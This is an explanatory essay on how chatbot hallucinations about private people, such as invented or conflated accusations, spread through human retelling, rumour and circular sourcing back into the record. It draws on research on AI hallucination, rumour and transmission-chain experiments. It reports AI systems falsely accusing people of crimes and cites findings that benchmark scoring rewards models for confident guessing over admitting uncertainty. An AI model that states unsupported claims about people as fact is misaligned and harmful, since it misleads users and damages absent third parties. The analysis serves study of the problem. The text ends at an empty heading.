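# How AI-generated falsehoods about people spread through human retelling and back into the record

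## How a false claim about a person starts and where it can travel

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions about people, and some of their answers are false. They have falsely attributed crimes and quotations to people. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) records an incident in which ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons. A false statement that an AI system presents as fact, with no source that supports it, is called a hallucination. What happens to the statement next depends largely on its readers, who may forget it, repeat it to a friend, or put it in writing where other readers and other AI systems will come across it.

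The program behind a chatbot is a language model, which developers build in two stages. During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts it until the probabilities it assigns to sequences of words come close to those in the text. It can then write by using those probabilities to pick one word after another. During post-training, the developers use examples and ratings to adjust the model so that it answers questions instead of just continuing a passage. Neither stage produces a file on each person that the model can look up. After a name that seldom occurs in the training text, "qualified in 2009" and "lost her licence in 2019" are both fluent continuations, and their fluency doesn't indicate which is true. Many chatbots can also search the web while answering, which gives the model pages to work from.

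### Why models invent details about people

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. They also asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

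Their explanation begins with an easier task than writing, namely sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can do duty as a sorter: call a statement valid if the model gives it more than some threshold probability, and an error otherwise. A model that sorts badly must also write badly, and Kalai and colleagues prove how badly:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of errors in what the model generates, and err_iiv ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") is its error rate when it sorts valid statements from erroneous ones. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to erroneous ones, which is tiny for birthdays because each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the training text at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. The result holds even if the training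 text contains no mistakes.

A model can learn the patterns in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that never saw a particular birthday cannot work it out. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, while another person's may appear only in an obituary. For arbitrary facts like these, the bound is that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things met only once so far.

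Most people have little written about them on the web. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) tested 15 models on facts about 200 individuals and found that models retain more about people with a greater web presence, and that larger models retain more. Developers also deliberately reduce the personal information in training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions filtering for this purpose, and *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes removing personally identifiable information from the training text for a family of open Swiss models. This protects privacy, but presumably it also leaves a model with less information to draw on when somebody asks about a private person.

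The theorem explains wrong details but not damning ones. Most dentists keep their licences, so a model whose probabilities match its training text should seldom say, unprompted, that a particular dentist had lost hers. A leading question probably makes the claim more likely, because "Why did she lose her licence?" presupposes the accusation and leaves only the details to be filled in.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests undermine post-training, which ought to fix much of this by teaching models to answer "I don't know". Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give "I don't know" no credit, the same as a wrong answer. If a model has a one in ten chance of being right, guessing scores 0.1 points on average and abstaining scores nothing, so a developer who tunes a model for high scores tunes it to guess. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question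 itself. If a wrong answer loses one point, the same guess scores −0.8 on average, and abstaining becomes the better policy. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, which also encourages guessing. The problem persists in recent models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which its model Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of.

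*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a 2024 proof by Ziwei Xu and others that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. Kalai and colleagues reply that one could easily build an error-free system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The two positions are largely compatible, because that system avoids errors by declining nearly every question. When someone asks whether a private citizen has a criminal past, declining to answer seems a minor drawback.

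A model can also confuse two people when it knows the facts that distinguish them. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) took pairs of similar scientists, wrote a biographical paragraph that fitted both, and added one fact that ruled out exactly one of them. They then had the model choose between the two names. In many of the cases where it chose wrongly, it answered correctly when they asked about the relevant facts separately. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to how often names and facts appear together in the training text. A description of a physicist who did *not* formulate special relativity may still produce the answer "Einstein", because the training text links Einstein and relativity so often that the association outweighs the word "not". Their mathematical version of this explanation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not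 change the balance between the candidates, an assumption they limit to candidates who rarely appear together in the training text. Private individuals can meet that condition, since someone obscure who shares a surname and a profession with someone notorious will rarely have appeared beside them in print.

### How often it happens now

The newest models make fewer factual errors than earlier ones, but developers seldom report error rates for questions about people. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made about 60% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced on three sets of difficult prompts. A month later, OpenAI again found substantially fewer errors in GPT-6 Astra, this time on conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes. Both system cards (a developer's accounts of its tests of a new model) warn that these prompts are harder than everyday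 ones, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. Neither gives separate results for questions about people.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a test called FActScore, which splits generated biographies of people with Wikipedia pages into single claims and checks each one. OpenAI measured an error rate of 3.7% for the model gpt-5-thinking with search off and 1.0% with search on. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites the 2023 study that introduced FActScore, which found no support for 42% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies. The two tests may have differed in some details, but the drop is clear. The improvement was not steady, however. In a table of OpenAI's own results that Anand compiled for the software vendor Aimon, the small model o4-mini erred on 48% of questions in a test of facts about people in April 2025, compared with 19% for GPT-4.5 two months earlier.

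More recently, Hu and colleagues used their scientist pairs to test eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models with search off. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. The pairs are deliberately easy to confuse, so the results are better evidence of how much models differ than of the error rate a typical user encounters. Newer models don't always abstain more often. Anthropic found that, without search, Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and so gave both more correct and more incorrect answers.

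There is much less evidence about private individuals, and nobody can currently say how often a leading chatbot is wrong about them. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) asked models for profiles of 30 computer scientists who had consented. One model without search, Qwen3 Coder, refused 96.67% of the time, and none of the facts it did give checked out. Before releasing Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues tried by hand to get the models to invent lawsuits about private people. The models refused in the vast majority of attempts, though results varied by name and language. In at least these two cases, much of the protection against false claims now comes from refusals, which an error rate that counts only answers would miss. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) compares machine-written autobiography with one woman's actual records and reports no known earlier benchmark built on verified records of a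 human life.

### Four kinds of false claim

Maren Quillby, a fictional example, is a small-town dentist with a clean professional record. A chatbot tells a user that she lost her licence in 2019. This false claim could have arisen in four ways, and a sceptical reader who checked it would find something different in each case.

A model may invent a false claim about a person entirely, and can also invent a source for it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of ChatGPT accusing a university professor of sexual misconduct and citing a non-existent article. Anyone who looks for the article will not find it, which is a warning that the claim may be false.

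It may be conflation, an error in which true facts about one person attach to another, often a namesake. In that case, another Quillby in another town did lose a licence. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) describes conflation as the way true facts become a false answer about someone. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) tried to induce it with 500 names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. They had models write biographies from Wikipedia passages. One model's "Dick Hanley" had the birth date of a swimmer and the death date of an American football figure. Wikipedia supports every claim in that biography, so FActScore gives it 100%. Chiang and Lee then had human annotators rescore the biographies, requiring all the claims about one apparent person to fit one real person. Llama-13b-chat's score fell from 94.8% to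 78.4%, and the score of the ChatGPT version then available fell from 98.3% to 92.1%. Those models are old now, but the test's weakness doesn't depend on their age, and it casts some doubt on the low error rates above for anyone with a common name.

A name alone cannot show which of two people with that name is meant. *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026), a study of historical figures from the Mongol world, included a test in which five models were given only the names of five pairs of different people with identical names. Every model wrongly matched every pair, but the false matches disappeared when the models also had passages from the sources. Five pairs is a very small sample, though a human reader given only two identical names could not tell the people apart either. Mix-ups can also happen between people with different names. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*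 (2026) examined 245 false answers by language models to Japanese questions and found many that replaced one name with another of the same type, such as one former prime minister with another.

The sentence about Quillby may also be a distortion of a real source. Perhaps she gave evidence against a colleague who lost his licence, and the model turned the witness into the offender. The same taxonomy includes a similar real case, in which ChatGPT accused a mayor of bribery when he had been the whistleblower. In that case, a reader who checks the claim about Quillby will find a genuine article with the right name, the right profession and the word "licence" in it, and a hurried reader may check no further.

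Finally, the model may be repeating a falsehood that was already online. Kalai and colleagues list this among the causes of error as "garbage in, garbage out". It is not strictly a hallucination, because a source supports the claim. The distinction makes no practical difference to Quillby, but it matters a great deal to anyone tracing the claim, since the page the model drew on may itself derive from an earlier chatbot's answer.

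### Six steps from answer to source

How could that come about? Suppose that the claim about Quillby began as pure invention. The full route has six steps.

1. The model states the claim. A man looking for a new dentist asks a chatbot about Quillby and reads that she lost her licence in 2019.

2. A user reads it and decides what to make of it. A look at the licensing board's register would end the matter. He does not look, and books elsewhere. Quillby has already lost something, and the same would go for a job applicant whose prospective employer consulted a chatbot, a possibility that *AI Gossip* (2025) raises.

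3. People retell it. He tells a neighbour that Quillby "apparently" lost her licence. "Apparently" is a hedge, a word or phrase that marks a claim as uncertain, and the neighbour may leave it out. She may also leave out the chatbot and credit the story to "someone who nearly went there". This is source shortening: dropping links when reporting where a claim came from, so that it seems closer to its origin than it is. Psychologists study retelling with transmission chains, experiments in which each participant retells what the previous one wrote, as in the telephone game. They watch among other things for negativity bias, the tendency for negative content to be remembered, retold or shared more than neutral or positive content.

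4. Someone writes it down. A volunteer adds a line about the lost licence to a wiki on the town's businesses. The claim has now entered the record, meaning written material that others consult and cite, such as encyclopedias, news archives, court papers and scholarly literature. It no longer depends on anybody's memory.

5. Others cite that text. A local news site takes the line from the wiki for an article on dental care, and a wiki editor then adds the article as the reference for the line. This is circular sourcing: a claim appears confirmed by several sources that all derive from one, sometimes from the very text they are used to support. Language models can add to the confusion with phantom references, citations to works that do not exist.

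6. A later AI system repeats it, either because the wiki and the article were in its training data (the training route) or because it found them through search while answering (the retrieval route).

The next person to ask about Quillby may therefore get the accusation with two links attached, and both links will work.

In practice, a claim may skip some of these steps or go through them in a different order. A writer might paste a chatbot's answer straight into an article without any neighbours retelling it first, and most false answers probably go no further than the person who asked. Researchers have tested the steps separately, using different materials and often claims that no machine produced. No study appears to have followed a single machine-made accusation from the first chatbot answer to the last, so even strong evidence about retelling doesn't show how often a retold claim reaches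 a wiki.

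## What rumour research and the philosophy of gossip predict

Psychologists were studying why people pass on unconfirmed stories long before a chatbot could start one. During the Second World War, American officials worried that rumours would damage morale, and the psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman proposed a formula for how much rumour a subject attracts. They called it the basic law of rumour:

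R ≈ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is how much the subject matters to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence about it is. Because i and a are multiplied, a rumour needs both. People in another country don't care whether Maren Quillby has a dental licence, so they won't talk about it however unclear the evidence is. Her patients do care, but they would have nothing left to wonder about if they had all just read the licensing board's register. Researchers still use the law. *Rumors Have Rules*, in Issues in Science and Technology, bases two dimensions of its framework for assessing rumours on the law and adds others, such as trust in official information, novelty and emotional tone.

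If the law is right, false claims about private people should spread locally and die out elsewhere. It is less clear what value *a* (ambiguity) should take when the claim comes from a chatbot, because the formula doesn't distinguish between how weak the evidence is and how much people doubt it. There is no evidence against Quillby, but the man who read the chatbot's answer may not doubt it, since it was fluent and definite.

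There is better evidence that importance and ambiguity each affect the spread of rumours than that their effects multiply. Allport and Postman adapted the formula from earlier research on how people make predictions, not from data on rumours. In a 1955 experiment that Bordia and DiFonzo describe in *Rumors during organizational change*, Schachter and Burdick planted a rumour in a girls' school that someone had stolen examination papers. Later they interrupted some classes and took a girl away without explanation. Pupils who saw this passed on rumours at nearly twice the rate of those who didn't. That result is equally consistent with adding the two factors and with multiplying them. To tell which is right, an experimenter has to vary both factors and test whether ambiguity stops having an effect when people don't care about the subject.

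In *Corporate rumor activity, belief and accuracy*, DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed senior communications executives and heads of public relations firms. They found that importance affected rumour activity through anxiety, while uncertainty raised anxiety by reducing people's sense of control. If both factors work through anxiety, either might be enough to start a rumour, which could not happen if rumour were the product of the two. The executives were recalling rumours they had dealt with, so this evidence is only suggestive. But a study of employees during a downsizing that halved their division also linked anxiety to retelling. Bordia and DiFonzo report that, at each of four points in time, more anxious and uncertain employees passed on a larger share of the rumours they heard.

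Donovan (2007), in *How Idle is Idle Talk*, raises the more basic objection that tellers often create the ambiguity themselves. In 1969 a rumour spread that Paul McCartney had died three years earlier and that a lookalike had taken his place. There was very little real doubt that he was alive, so believers had to create it. In the internet discussions of child abduction that Donovan studied, believers insisted that nobody could know how many children had disappeared this way. If people can create ambiguity (*a*), it is not an independent cause of rumour, and the formula loses much of its predictive power. Someone who sees Quillby's name on the register, for example, can always create doubt by replying that licensing boards protect their own.

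### Rumour, gossip and accuracy

*Rumor, Gossip and Urban Legends* (DiFonzo and Bordia, 2007) distinguishes rumour from gossip by what people use them for, though the words mean nearly the same thing in ordinary speech. Rumours are unverified statements that help people make sense of an unclear situation or manage a threat. Gossip is "evaluative social talk about individuals", which people use to bond, learn a group's norms, raise their own standing and shut others out. Gossip may rest on good evidence. A patient who asks around about the story because she has an appointment with Quillby on Thursday is taking part in rumour, while two acquaintances who enjoy it over dinner are gossiping. Some cases are mixed, and DiFonzo and Bordia give President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky as an example.

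The distinction matters for a false claim because the patient wants to know whether it is true, whereas the diners can get what they want from it even if it is false. Gossip also tends to be unkind. DiFonzo and Bordia cite an analysis of gossip on a college campus that classed 68% of it as meant to shame its target and 2% as meant to honour them, although they note that another researcher found the contrary. Such figures describe the mix of gossip and don't show that any particular claim becomes nastier when somebody repeats it.

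People also don't pass on every piece of bad news. Business students were more willing to repeat a rumour that their school would rise in the rankings than one that it would fall, and Bordia and DiFonzo connect this with a general reluctance to deliver bad news. That reluctance probably does little to protect Quillby, because the news is bad for her but useful to the hearer, and a friend who kept quiet might feel guilty afterwards.

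Rumours can be reliable. DiFonzo and Bordia surveyed employees and public relations professionals about workplace rumours they had heard, and Rochester Institute of Technology's *The Truth about Rumors and Why We Believe Them* summarises the result by saying that most were 95% accurate. People may remember rumours that came true better than others, which would inflate the figure, but *It happened to a friend of a friend* (Altay, Claidière and Mercier, 2020) reviews older studies with similar results. Soldiers' and co-workers' rumours about their own working lives were nearly always true, while rumours after natural disasters and during ethnic violence were often wildly wrong.

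Altay and colleagues attribute much of the difference to sources. In a small group, a rumour comes with a named source, as in "John said that Mary is going to lose her job." Hearers can judge whether John would know, and they can blame him if he is wrong, which gives him a reason to be careful. When a rumour is something "everybody says", hearers have nobody to blame if it is false.

Quillby's town has most of the conditions that keep rumours accurate. People know her and one another, and the register is public. The claim, though, started with an AI system, which faces no social penalty for being wrong. The neighbours can blame the man who repeated it, but he can truthfully answer that he only said what he had read.

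### Can a chatbot gossip?

The philosophers Joel Krueger and Lucy Osler argue in *AI Gossip* that chatbots do more than supply material for human gossip. Their deliberately minimal definition of gossip requires a speaker, a hearer and an absent subject. The content must also be "juicy", meaning it is not common knowledge and implies that the subject broke a moral, legal or even aesthetic norm. "Steve dresses like a toddler" counts as juicy, but "Karen works for an insurance company" meets neither condition.

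The chatbot's answer about Quillby meets these conditions. She is absent, losing a licence implies misconduct, and the claim can hardly be common knowledge, since nobody believed it before the chatbot produced it.

Krueger and Osler add that gossip feels intimate, as though the speaker had saved it for this particular hearer. They locate that intimacy in the hearer's experience, since they don't think chatbots are conscious or enjoy a scandal. Companies make chat windows resemble messaging apps, let the chatbot draw on earlier conversations and give it a friendly voice, so a remark about a third party can feel like a confidence from a friend. Krueger and Osler suggest that companies might even gain by allowing gossip, since it could make users more attached to the product, but they cite no company that has designed a chatbot for that purpose.

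Krueger and Osler call this bot-to-user gossip. They distinguish it from bot-to-bot gossip, which they call "feral" and in which one system's output reaches another, for instance through training data. Their main example is Kevin Roose, a reporter whom several chatbots disparaged after he published an unsettling account of one of them. Among people, even juicy gossip has to be plausible, because listeners stop trusting someone who exaggerates too much. Krueger and Osler argue that exchanges between AI systems have no such check, so claims can keep growing more extreme without any human noticing.

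Krueger and Osler call the resulting harms technosocial because they affect a person's social life and cross between online and offline settings. Someone who believes a chatbot's advice to eat rocks gets hurt, but someone who believes its claim that Quillby lost her licence only changes dentist, and the harm falls on Quillby, who took no part in the conversation. Krueger and Osler list damage to reputation, blacklisting, shame, and the distress that follows from all of these. Blacklisting can be "soft", meaning that employers or clients quietly stay away and never say why. They compare these harms with a case from before chatbots, in which a man in his thirties missed out on jobs and relationships because anyone who searched for his name could discover that he had spent a short time in prison as a juvenile. He could run the same search himself, whereas a chatbot can answer different users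 differently, so Quillby might ask about herself and see nothing wrong.

DiFonzo and Bordia's definition of gossip seems to require a motive, or at least a social network that the talk helps to build or maintain, and a chatbot belongs to no such network. Krueger and Osler reply that the boundaries of gossip are messy even among people, and that the label is useful because it draws attention to a distinct kind of harm. That is a reasonable defence for bot-to-user gossip, where a human hearer can feel the intimacy. It works less well between AI systems, where no one feels anything, and there Krueger and Osler rely on a structural resemblance to human gossip. Whether the chatbot was gossiping matters less to the fate of a false claim once a user has repeated it to a neighbour, because human motives are then involved either way.

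The claim about exaggeration matters more, but Krueger and Osler assume it rather than show it. The University of Exeter's *Feral AI gossip with the potential to spread damage and shame*, which publicised their paper, states as fact that bot-to-bot gossip continues "to embellish and exaggerate without being checked". Establishing this would require comparing one system's output with what the next system made of it, and finding the second version worse. The Roose case has no such sequence. Several models made hostile remarks, but each could have drawn them separately from the same published articles.

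The reasoning also has a gap, because removing the checks on exaggeration does not by itself cause exaggeration. People exaggerate because a better story brings them attention or closeness, and Krueger and Osler themselves say that AI systems get no such reward. Other pressures might still push models towards exaggeration, since they learn from text full of human gossip and developers may train them towards answers that users find engaging. But models also tend to produce probable continuations rather than improbable ones, which ought to count against the wildest claims. This tendency is not the check that a doubtful friend provides, and it does nothing to stop a false claim that sounds ordinary, but it is enough to make "unchecked" too strong a word.

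### The sceptics' case

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded* that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already easy to produce and find, but most go unnoticed, and a small group of very active users accounts for most of the consumption. These users differ from others in their taste for such material, which tends to go with low trust in institutions or strong partisanship. Conspiracy theories are available everywhere online, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. The researchers conclude that demand limits misinformation, and that generative AI changes little because it increases the supply without increasing demand or attention.

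They apply the same reasoning to quality. AI might make false content more appealing, but it can also improve reliable content. Because people see so much more reliable content, the gain in appeal for misleading content would have to be 20 to 100 times larger to outweigh the gain for reliable content. In *Generative AI and elections*, Simon and Altay later made a similar case about voting.

This is persuasive about political falsehoods, where one story can stand in for another. Simon and colleagues point out that the particular content matters less than the broad narrative it supports, and somebody who wants to read that a party is corrupt can always find something. But someone looking for a dentist wants information about Quillby in particular. People already wanted that information, but there was no accusation to find until the chatbot made one. They are few, perhaps a few hundred in one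 town, so the sceptics may still be right that the risk to society is small, even if a ruined dental practice can be a disaster for one person.

They set accidental errors aside as beyond the scope of their article, but they see no "clear route" by which mistakes in the hands of well-intentioned users would spread and create a significant risk for society. They expect publishers' controls to keep most errors out of the news, though they add that publishers may fail to impose such controls and that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

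Sceptics also suggest that panics about new media may rest on the mistaken assumption that people are gullible. Mercier's work with Altay and Claidière gives this some support, because participants found a rumour more plausible when it came from somebody in a position to know. If people weigh sources this way, they should discount a claim that they know came from a chatbot.

People may not reliably discount a claim because an AI made it. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* found, in two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants, that a misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether they believed its author was a human or a machine. Warning people beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the content afterwards worked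 much better, and only the warning and correction together eliminated the influence. This is a problem for Quillby, because nobody is likely to publish a correction about a provincial dentist. However, the experiments measured people's reasoning, not their willingness to repeat an accusation.

Being careful about what to believe is also different from being careful about what to repeat. *Rumor, Trust and Civil Society* observes that people often pass on a rumour as a question, hoping that somebody will confirm it. Someone who asks "Did you hear that Quillby lost her licence?" hasn't claimed that she did, but has still given the listener the idea. Some of the believers Donovan studied went further and defended even a false warning about kidnappers, because it might make mothers more careful. A vigilant person could believe very little of the story about Quillby and still mention it to a friend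 just in case.

Doubt can make a false story more believable. When the debunkers Donovan describes asked why no newspaper had reported the abductions, believers added that the shopping centre had paid for silence. The psychologist A. Chorus, by contrast, proposed in 1953 that a rumour becomes more accurate as sceptical people pass it on. The outcome probably depends on whether anyone in the conversation can check the facts. If nobody can, tellers learn which details people question and replace them, which makes the claim more believable but no more accurate.

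### Where the predictions differ

None of these authors sets out a test for false accusations that begin with a machine, but their arguments lead to different expectations, including about tone. If Krueger and Osler are right, a claim should grow harsher from one AI system to the next, but among people only as far as hearers will tolerate. If hearers are as vigilant as the sceptics suppose, an extreme claim should become milder or die out. Rumour research allows for both. Allport and Postman reported that stories become shorter and the surviving details stand out more, whereas Peterson and Gist, in 1951, described snowballing, in which tellers add material. Shortening alone could harm Quillby if the hedge is dropped, because the accusation then sounds certain although nobody has exaggerated what she did. A useful test would therefore score the seriousness of the accusation separately from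 how certainly the teller states it.

People may also filter claims by choosing not to repeat them. The sceptical view implies that many people will drop the claim, and that more will do so if they know a chatbot produced it. Krueger and Osler's view implies that people will repeat a believable claim but not an absurd one, while AI systems will pass on both. DiFonzo and Bordia's findings give more weight to the hearer's own stake, so an anxious patient should repeat the claim more readily than a stranger, even if the source is poor. Testing these predictions requires an experiment that lets participants keep quiet. An experiment that tells everyone to retell the story can show how the wording changes, but not how many people would have said nothing.

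The views also differ on whether such claims reach the record. Simon and colleagues expect professional checks to stop most of them, at least in the news. Krueger and Osler expect AI output to enter the material from which later systems learn, with no editor to stop it. Rumour research offers less guidance here because it has mostly studied talk. The argument from demand is weakest on this point, because low demand keeps a story from reaching a large audience but doesn't keep it out of the record. A line on a town wiki needs only one volunteer to write it, and it can sit there unread until a search tool finds it.

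## Experiments in which people retell a story down a chain

In ordinary life, people seldom have a copy of a rumour's first version, so they can't tell how much the rumour has changed. In a transmission chain, the experimenter chooses the first version and can compare later versions with it. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method and published his results in 1932.

Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) describe a typical chain in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution*. The first participant reads or hears some material and recalls it, and each later participant receives only the previous person's recollection. The experimenter runs several chains from the same material, because a change that appears in most of them is unlikely to be one person's quirk. To look for a bias, the experimenter includes two kinds of content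 and compares how quickly people lose each kind. The experimenter usually scores the retellings by splitting the text into small units of meaning and counting those that survive in each retelling and any that people added.

Bartlett's material ranged from Native American folk tales to descriptions of sporting events. The retellings became much shorter, until only the gist remained. His English participants also dropped the supernatural events in the folk tales, which made no sense to them, or replaced them with more familiar ones. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a memory around what they already know and seldom reproduce it exactly. Folk tales survived better than his other material, and he thought this was because people already know how a folk tale usually goes. By the same reasoning, a false accusation should be easy to rebuild, since people already know the story of the professional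 struck off for misconduct.

In 1947 Allport and Postman published chain experiments in which one participant described a picture to another who could not see it, who then described it to a third. Allport and Postman named three kinds of change in the retellings: levelling, sharpening and assimilation. Suppose a chatbot writes that Maren Quillby, a dentist who has practised in the town for years, reportedly lost her licence in 2019 after a dispute about record-keeping. Levelling is the loss of detail. Someone who forgets the years of practice, the record-keeping and the word "reportedly" will say that Quillby lost her licence in 2019. Sharpening is the greater prominence of whatever remains, so the lost licence, once one detail among several, is now the whole story. Assimilation is change towards what the teller expects. A neighbour who assumes that dentists lose their licences for hurting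 people may say that she injured a patient, and may sincerely believe that he heard this.

In the best-known of Allport and Postman's pictures, a white man holding a razor argues with a Black man on an underground train. In many of the chains, people remembered the quarrel and the razor but, following a stereotype, came to say that the Black man held it. A language model makes a similar mistake, though for different reasons, when it attributes one person's offence to another. Later experiments, which Mesoudi and Whiten review, also found that stories shift towards gender stereotypes as people retell them.

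In all these experiments, a retelling counts as accurate if it matches the first text. This standard suits folk tales, but if the first text is a false claim about Quillby, a participant who remembers it perfectly will pass on the whole falsehood, and forgetting some of it may help her. The results below are therefore most useful for showing which parts of a story people lose.

### Whether bad news survives better

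*The sky is falling* (Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct test of negativity bias in a retelling chain. The study had 368 participants, in 92 chains of four, retell a story containing clearly good, clearly bad and ambiguous events. Bad events survived better than good ones, and people increasingly retold the ambiguous events as bad. The survival of bad events correlated with the negative reading of ambiguous ones.

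The second result is more worrying for anyone whose record is blameless but incomplete. The sentence "Quillby stopped practising for a few months in 2019" is ambiguous, since she might have been ill, on holiday or under investigation. An AI system could write that sentence without accusing her of anything, and people retelling it down a chain could still turn it into an accusation.

Bebbington and colleagues had also expected anxious participants to favour bad news more strongly, but using videos to raise or lower anxiety made no difference. This seems to conflict with the rumour research in which anxious employees passed on more of what they heard, but those employees could choose whether to speak, whereas everyone in a chain has to. Anxiety may make people readier to repeat a rumour without making their version of it any worse. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*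 reports a reduction rather than no effect. Its participants read six articles about a chemical and then had 17 minutes to write a message about it to another participant.

Other researchers raised two objections in Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of Bebbington's paper. Thomas Müller pointed out that the story had no neutral events. More of the ambiguous events became good or bad than stayed ambiguous, so he suspected that people favour any clearly emotional event, including good ones. Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if participants had believed the story was true. Fiction needs problems for a plot, but a true story can be dull. Kelly's objection is harder to dismiss because participants may have kept the bad events for the sake of the plot, which has nothing to do with how people treat news.

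Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared neutral content with three kinds of bad content that had helped stories survive in earlier chains: negative content, threat and disgust. For each kind, Acerbi ran 120 chains of three people, with 1,080 participants in Britain in total. Half of the chains began with a short story that included the bad content, and the other half began with the same story with one detail changed. In the disgust story, for example, 500 people caught a disease at a fictional hospital, either from contaminated faeces in the toilets or, in the other version, by touch. Participants read the story and then rewrote it on a new screen as if they were telling a friend.

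Only negative content had an advantage on both of Acerbi's measures. The first measure covered the whole story, including the details that both versions shared. On that measure, negative and threatening stories kept more of their content than the neutral versions, but the disgusting story did not. When Acerbi looked only at the one detail that differed, the negative and disgusting details did better than their neutral counterparts, and the threatening detail had no advantage.

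Even that result rests on a single negative story. Running many chains reduces the influence of unusual participants but not of an unusual story, and Acerbi notes that readers' ratings of the negative version differed more from those of its neutral counterpart than was the case for the other two. Confidence in the bias comes mainly from similar results with different stories in different laboratories. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, also found that negative emotional information was among the most powerful influences on what survived, while positive emotional information had no such advantage.

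Some chain experiments have had different results. Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2019), in *Social transmission favours the ‘morally good’ over the ‘merely arousing’*, tested whether people preferentially transmit moral content of any kind, morally bad content, or morally good content. They found an advantage for morally good content, but not for moral content in general. They suggest that talking about virtue helps people to bond and to avoid making a bad impression. An earlier chain experiment with urban legends, which Acerbi cites, found an advantage for emotional content in general.

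This matters for Quillby because the accusation that she lost her licence is about morality as well as being negative. If the virtue result holds widely, "Quillby treated a family free of charge" might spread as easily as the accusation. But nobody has made up that story about her, so her neighbours can only repeat the accusation or repeat nothing.

People also find bad news slightly easier to believe. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete (2014) worded each of ten facts both as a hazard and as a benefit. A hazard version might give the share of people who suffer some harm, and the benefit version the share who escape it. On a scale from 1 to 7, 202 American volunteers rated how likely the statements were to be true. Hazards averaged 4.74 and benefits 4.34. Fessler and colleagues explain this by arguing that ignoring a real danger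 usually does more harm than taking a needless precaution. A second study found that the bias was strongest in people who see the world as dangerous.

A patient who hears the story about Quillby is in this position. Finding another dentist is a small inconvenience compared with being treated by someone who has lost her licence, so believing the story looks prudent. The mistake harms Quillby, but the patient doesn't take that harm into account.

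### Stories about other people

People may remember an accusation better simply because it is a story about a person. Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006), in *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, compared gossip, which they defined as information about intense relationships between third parties, with material about one individual's behaviour and about the physical environment. Participants transmitted more of the gossip, and more accurately, than the non-social material. In a second experiment, they made the texts equally coherent and added an unscandalous story about everyday social contact. Gossip again did better than the non-social texts, but the everyday story did just as well as gossip.

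They concluded that people favour social information in general and that scandal adds nothing. Berl and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between gossip and basic social interaction, although they counted any interaction involving third parties as gossip, however mild. A master's thesis at the University of Edinburgh, *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), partly repeated the experiment but found no clear gap between social and non-social stories. Participants did, however, recall the gossip far more accurately than the ordinary social story. The thesis suggests that surprise and high stakes also matter. A student project deserves less weight than the published experiments, but the suggestion is reasonable, since gossip tends to involve both, unlike ordinary social contact.

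On this definition, "Quillby lost her licence" is barely gossip, because it concerns one person and an official register and involves no relationship. "Quillby lost her licence because her business partner reported her" adds a betrayal, and the results of Mesoudi and colleagues imply that people would remember it better. A teller who adds the partner, perhaps because the story seems incomplete without one, would then make the accusation more likely to survive the next retelling. This would be a form of snowballing that helps the rumour spread, even if nobody in the chain intends it.

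The content of a story may also affect how it is retold more than the teller's standing does. The review *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (Stubbersfield, 2022) reports that, in the experiment by Berl and colleagues, a speaker's prestige influenced the retelling less than social, threatening or negative content did. This fits poorly with the view that people protect themselves by weighing sources, but it does not refute it, because prestige is different from being in a position to know. A respected accountant has no special knowledge of dentists' licences, so a vigilant listener ought to ignore the accountant's prestige on that subject.

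### Warnings and the people who pass them on

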